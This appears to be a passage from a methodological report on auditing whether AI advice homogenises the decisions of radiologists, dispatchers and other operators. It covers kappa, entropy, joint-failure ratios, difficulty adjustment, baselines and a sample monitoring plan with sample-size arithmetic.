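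Giving the advice to a random half of the operators keeps the effect of practice from being mistaken for an effect of the advice, as could have happened in the brittle-bone study. For future studies, Pauling and colleagues suggest adding readers who never use the tool, or who use it in the first round instead of the second. With eight operators split at random, every case provides six pairs of operators who have the advice and six pairs who don't, all on the same day.

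The repeated cases matter because people are less consistent than they think. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which surgeons judged the same 19 test cases twice. In 12 of the cases, at least 20% of the answers changed. Some of the disagreement between colleagues is therefore only this kind of fluctuation. If advice removes only the fluctuation, the group has lost no real difference of opinion.

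Many hospitals already hold meetings to discuss difficult cases, and Kahneman regards these as a wasted opportunity. Usually one person prepares the case and the others converge on that person's view. If everyone wrote down a judgement before the discussion, the meeting would also serve as a small audit of how much their judgements differ.

### Measures of agreement and what each needs

For numbers, such as doses or risk estimates, the natural measure is the variance between operators on each case, averaged over all the cases. It requires no knowledge of the right answer. Auditors can also split it into two parts:

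system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

Level noise is the variation between operators' averages, as when one doctor's risk estimates average four points higher than another's for the same patients. Pattern noise is the remaining variation, which arises because operators react differently to particular cases. Two doctors may have the same average but disagree about which patients are in danger. Measuring the two separately helps to identify why decisions have become more uniform, because a briefing on how to use the scale would mainly reduce level noise, whereas shared advice reduces both.

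Categories call for kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two radiologists each recall 10% of women and agree on 91% of them. By chance they would agree on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82%, so kappa is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. If each later recalls only 5% and they still agree on 91%, chance agreement rises to 90.5% and kappa falls to about 0.05. A system that changes how often radiologists recall patients can therefore change kappa greatly while raw agreement stays the same, so auditors should report both kappa and raw agreement.

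The definition of a case also affects the result. In Pauling and colleagues' study, kappa rose by 0.22 for whole examinations but by 0.13 for individual fractures, from 0.53 to 0.66. The radiologists' agreement increased more on whether a child had a fracture than on where the fractures were.

When operators choose among many possible actions, entropy measures the range they use. If *p*ᵢ is the share of operators who choose action *i*, then

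entropy = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …),

and 2 raised to this power is the effective number of actions. Suppose 20 grid dispatchers face the same simulated overload and five choose each of four plans. The entropy is 2, which corresponds to four plans. If 17 of them later choose one plan and the other three choose one each, entropy falls to 0.85, or about 1.8 plans. Auditors have to calculate this separately for each case. Dispatchers who vary their plans from day to day but always choose the same one as their colleagues would have high entropy over a year, although they never disagree. The groups also need to be the same size, because four people can't choose more than four actions.

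To tell shared mistakes from shared correct answers, auditors need to measure the correlation between operators' errors, which requires knowing the right answer in each case. If an expert panel supplies those answers, they may be unreliable too. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found that inconsistent human labels changed estimates of how well both people and AI systems performed, often by statistically significant margins. The panel should also work without seeing the system's advice, because otherwise it may copy the same mistake the operators did and record it as correct.

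### When everyone fails the same case

Correlation describes two people at a time. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure for any number of decision-makers:

ratio = share of cases that all of them fail / product of their individual failure rates.

The product of the failure rates is the share of cases that all the reviewers would fail on if their failures were independent, so a ratio of 1 means no more shared failures than expected. Suppose three reviewers each fail on 10% of cases. If their failures were independent, all three would fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. If all three actually fail on 2%, the ratio is 2% / 0.1% = 20.

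Bommasani and colleagues were concerned with people who depend on several organisations, such as a job applicant whom every employer rejects. They note that the measure applies to human decision-makers as well as models. A "failure" can also be a rejection or another bad outcome, so the ratio can be used even when nobody knows the correct decision.

Its size is hard to compare between groups. Three reviewers who each fail on 10% of cases can't all fail on more than 10%, so their ratio can't exceed 100. For three reviewers who each fail on half of the cases, the limit is 4. With two operators who have the same failure rate *p* and an error correlation of *r*,

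ratio = 1 + *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The ratio of how often two operators both fail to how often they would if their failures were independent can rise even when patients are much better off. If the correlation between their failures stays at one third while each operator's failure rate falls from 10% to 1%, the ratio rises from 4 to 34, but the share of cases on which both fail drops from 4% to 0.34%.

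Toups and colleagues found that all three commercial systems failed on 12.9% of the cases in one set of speech recordings, about five times the expected rate. In another set, all three failed on only 0.2% of the cases, but this was roughly 200 times the expected rate because each system was so accurate. A department should therefore report the share of joint failures and each system's failure rate along with the ratio of observed to expected joint failures.

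### What shared data and shared models did

Bommasani and colleagues used their measure to test whether shared components lead to shared failures. In the first experiments, each model in a small group predicted something different about the same people, such as whether a loan was a good risk or whether it exceeded a certain amount. The models in a group trained either on the same records or on separate samples from the same source.

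Across three datasets and four types of model, sharing the records generally raised the ratio, though in some comparisons it had no effect or lowered it. The gap between the two arrangements closed as the datasets grew. Their error rates were nearly identical, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the additional shared failures. In census data, the ratio was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1, so an auditor who compared only groups would have missed people whom every model failed.

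Shared models gave mixed results. The researchers built classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, some from scratch and some by adapting CLIP, a large general-purpose image model. They expected the classifiers built on CLIP to share more failures, but those built from scratch had the highest ratio. The researchers suspect the classifiers built from scratch had learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training helped the others avoid this.

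In the text experiments, the classifiers that left the shared language model unchanged and trained only a final layer had the most homogeneous failures, as predicted. But classifiers that kept 99.92% of the shared model's parameters unchanged did about as well on this measure as those that adjusted all of them. These comparisons measured failures by group, because the texts had no individuals in common. The experiments give a hospital good reason to ask whether two products share training data, but the hospital can't infer from the answer how often the products will fail together.

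### Hard cases produce shared failures too

Reviewers who tend to fail on the same hard cases can produce a high ratio that is easily mistaken for an effect of AI. Suppose the three reviewers have never used AI or discussed their work. One case in ten is hard, and each reviewer fails on 60% of the hard cases and 4.4% of the others, or about 10% of all cases. All three then fail together on about 0.1 × 0.6³ = 2.2% of cases, which gives a ratio of about 22, higher than the 20 in the earlier example.

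Real doctors show the same pattern. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 images of skin lesions that had been diagnosed by biopsy. Both pairs were right together and wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, and the effect was stronger for the dermatologists. On the images that both dermatologists got right, the models' errors overlapped almost exactly as much as independent errors would. Much of the overlap in the models' errors therefore seems to come from lesions that people also find difficult.

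Difficulty for people doesn't explain every joint failure. All three commercial systems failed on some photographs of facial expressions that most or all of ten human annotators had labelled alike. The models in the skin study also failed together most often on the darkest skin, 8.2 percentage points above the expected rate, compared with 1.5 points below it on the lightest skin. The dermatologists showed no significant difference of this kind. An overall figure can hide such differences, so auditors should check joint failures separately for different groups of patients.

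Statisticians can try to remove the effect of difficulty. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) did this in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each respondent's ability from the answers. They applied it to 72 language models that had answered 14,042 questions, and to a second set of 451 models. Once they allowed for difficulty, the correlations between models shrank substantially, and some turned slightly negative.

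But the adjustment can also remove real uniformity. Jo and colleagues trained 57 models to predict people's incomes. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees. When the researchers analysed only the random forests, the models hardly seemed correlated, because any case that random forests tend to get wrong looked hard. The correlation appeared once they added other types of model, so uniformity was hardest to detect when nearly all the models shared it. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern of agreement.

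If every dispatcher in a control room uses the same system, they might all fail on the cases it gets wrong, and those cases would look hard in the statistics. The estimate of difficulty has to come from people who haven't seen the system's advice. Jo and colleagues advise choosing a baseline on theoretical grounds, checking whether other reasonable baselines lead to the same conclusion, and investigating if they don't.

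### Baselines without the advice

The most reliable baseline comes from hiding the advice on randomly chosen cases, as in the method for estimating the switch fraction. Here, though, several operators have to judge each of these cases unaided so that their decisions can be compared. Because the cases are chosen at random, hard cases are as likely as easy ones to have the advice hidden. If the ratio is 22 without advice and 40 with it, the advice can account for the rise from 22 to 40, but not for the first 22.

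If hiding the system's advice on live cases would put patients at risk, a hospital can use past cases or ask for extra readings after a patient's treatment is under way. If an extra reading reveals a missed fracture, the hospital must act on it. Operators who have used a system for years may have learned to decide as it does, so their decisions may be unusually alike even without its advice. Comparing their decisions with and without advice would then understate how much the system has changed them.

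An organisation with several sites can introduce the system at one site after another, in random order. Suppose kappa rises from 0.50 to 0.65 at a hospital that has adopted it, and from 0.50 to 0.58 over the same months at one still waiting. A new guideline might explain the 0.08 rise they share, which leaves 0.07 as the estimated effect of the system. But with only two hospitals, anything else that happened at one of them could explain the 0.07. Thousands more cases wouldn't solve this, because the number of sites limits the comparison. Staff who work at both hospitals may also carry habits between them.

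Making some sites wait is easy to defend while the supplier can install the system at only one site a month. The wait becomes harder to defend once the first sites have fewer deaths, so the organisers should agree beforehand which results would end it.

Records from before adoption are the cheapest baseline, and using them doesn't require anyone to work without the system's advice. They are also the easiest to misread, because staff, patients and guidelines change over the same period. Many archives contain only one judgement per case, so they can't show how often operators disagreed about the same case. Staff can judge old cases again, but this measures how they judge today, not how they judged before the system arrived. Using old records to study named employees also raises a question of consent, since the hospital collected the records to treat patients.

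### Which methods have a record with working operators

The methods differ greatly in how far researchers have tested them on people at work:

| Method | Whom researchers have studied |
|---|---|
| Noise audit | Insurance staff and investment analysts, without AI advice |
| Kappa with and without advice | Radiologists and other clinicians, on past images |
| Observed and expected joint failures | AI models, including commercial systems, and two dermatologists without AI |
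| Error correlation adjusted for difficulty | AI models only |
| Entropy, or staggered introduction, to detect homogenisation | Apparently no working operators |

Researchers have randomly assigned AI advice to working judges and hospital units, but the reported results concern mistakes and deaths, not whether decisions became more alike. Evidence on how much operators disagree without AI is easier to find, though often under other names. Dlugos and colleagues reviewed 14 medical studies of such disagreement, none of which discussed it as "noise". A department looking for comparable figures can search for "inter-rater reliability".

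### A monitoring plan for one radiology department

Suppose eight radiologists are about to start using software that marks fractures. One of them reports each X-ray, so their normal work would never reveal homogenisation. The department could proceed as follows:

1. Before the launch, hold an audit with 100 ordinary past X-rays and 40 on which a trial run of the software made a mistake. For each image, four radiologists chosen at random see the software's marks.
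2. Repeat the audit after six months and then once a year, with new images chosen in the same way.
3. Every week, have a second radiologist read ten recent X-rays with the software but without the first radiologist's report.
4. Decide before the first audit which results would lead to a change.

The department uses the 100 ordinary images to measure agreement. For each image, it calculates the share of pairs who agree, separately for the four radiologists with marks and the four without, and takes the difference between the two shares. If these differences have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, their average has a margin of error of 1.96 × 30/√100, or about 6 points. The audit would usually detect a rise in agreement from 80% to 90%, but not one from 80% to 83%. Halving the margin would take 400 images. The change in the average difference from one audit to another has a margin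 of about 8 points, because both results are uncertain.

Shared mistakes need a different approach because they are rare. Suppose two unaided radiologists miss the same 2% of fractures, and the software would double this to 4%. A test would need about 1,100 fractures in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If one X-ray in five shows a fracture, that means more than 5,500 X-rays with the software's marks and as many without, far too many for eight people to reread.

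The effect should be much larger on images that the software got wrong. If two radiologists make the same mistake on 20% of these images without the marks and on 50% with them, about 36 images in each condition are enough to detect the difference, so 40 leaves a small margin. The department has to analyse these images separately and account for how rare they are. If the software errs on 5% of ordinary X-rays, that 30-point increase adds shared mistakes on 1.5% of all X-rays. The software may prevent more shared mistakes than that on the other 95%.

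At two minutes an image, the audit takes each radiologist four hours and 40 minutes, which the department could divide into two sessions. As in the Imperial simulation, bad advice is far more common in the audit than in daily work, so the audit may understate how often radiologists copy the software's mistakes.

The weekly readings provide 520 comparisons a year. At 90% agreement, the margin of error is under 3 points for a year and about 5 for a quarter. The comparisons can show a drift in agreement but not its cause, because everyone reads with the marks. A sudden rise would therefore be a reason to bring the next audit forward. If agreement also rises among the radiologists who work without marks in the audits, they may have absorbed patterns in the software's marks, or a training course may have raised agreement.

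Growing agreement among the radiologists is no reason for alarm if they share fewer mistakes. But if they increasingly repeat the software's errors, the department could have a second reader check some X-rays without the software's marks. Someone other than the radiologists' manager should keep the individual answers, because colleagues in a group of eight can easily guess who gave which.

This would be harder in a control room with five dispatchers. If each simulated overload takes 20 minutes, 12 of them fill four hours. The same calculation then gives a margin of about 17 points, so only a very large change would stand out. Several grid companies that use the same software could run the same scenarios and pool their results, as long as their dispatchers know the simulated grid equally well.
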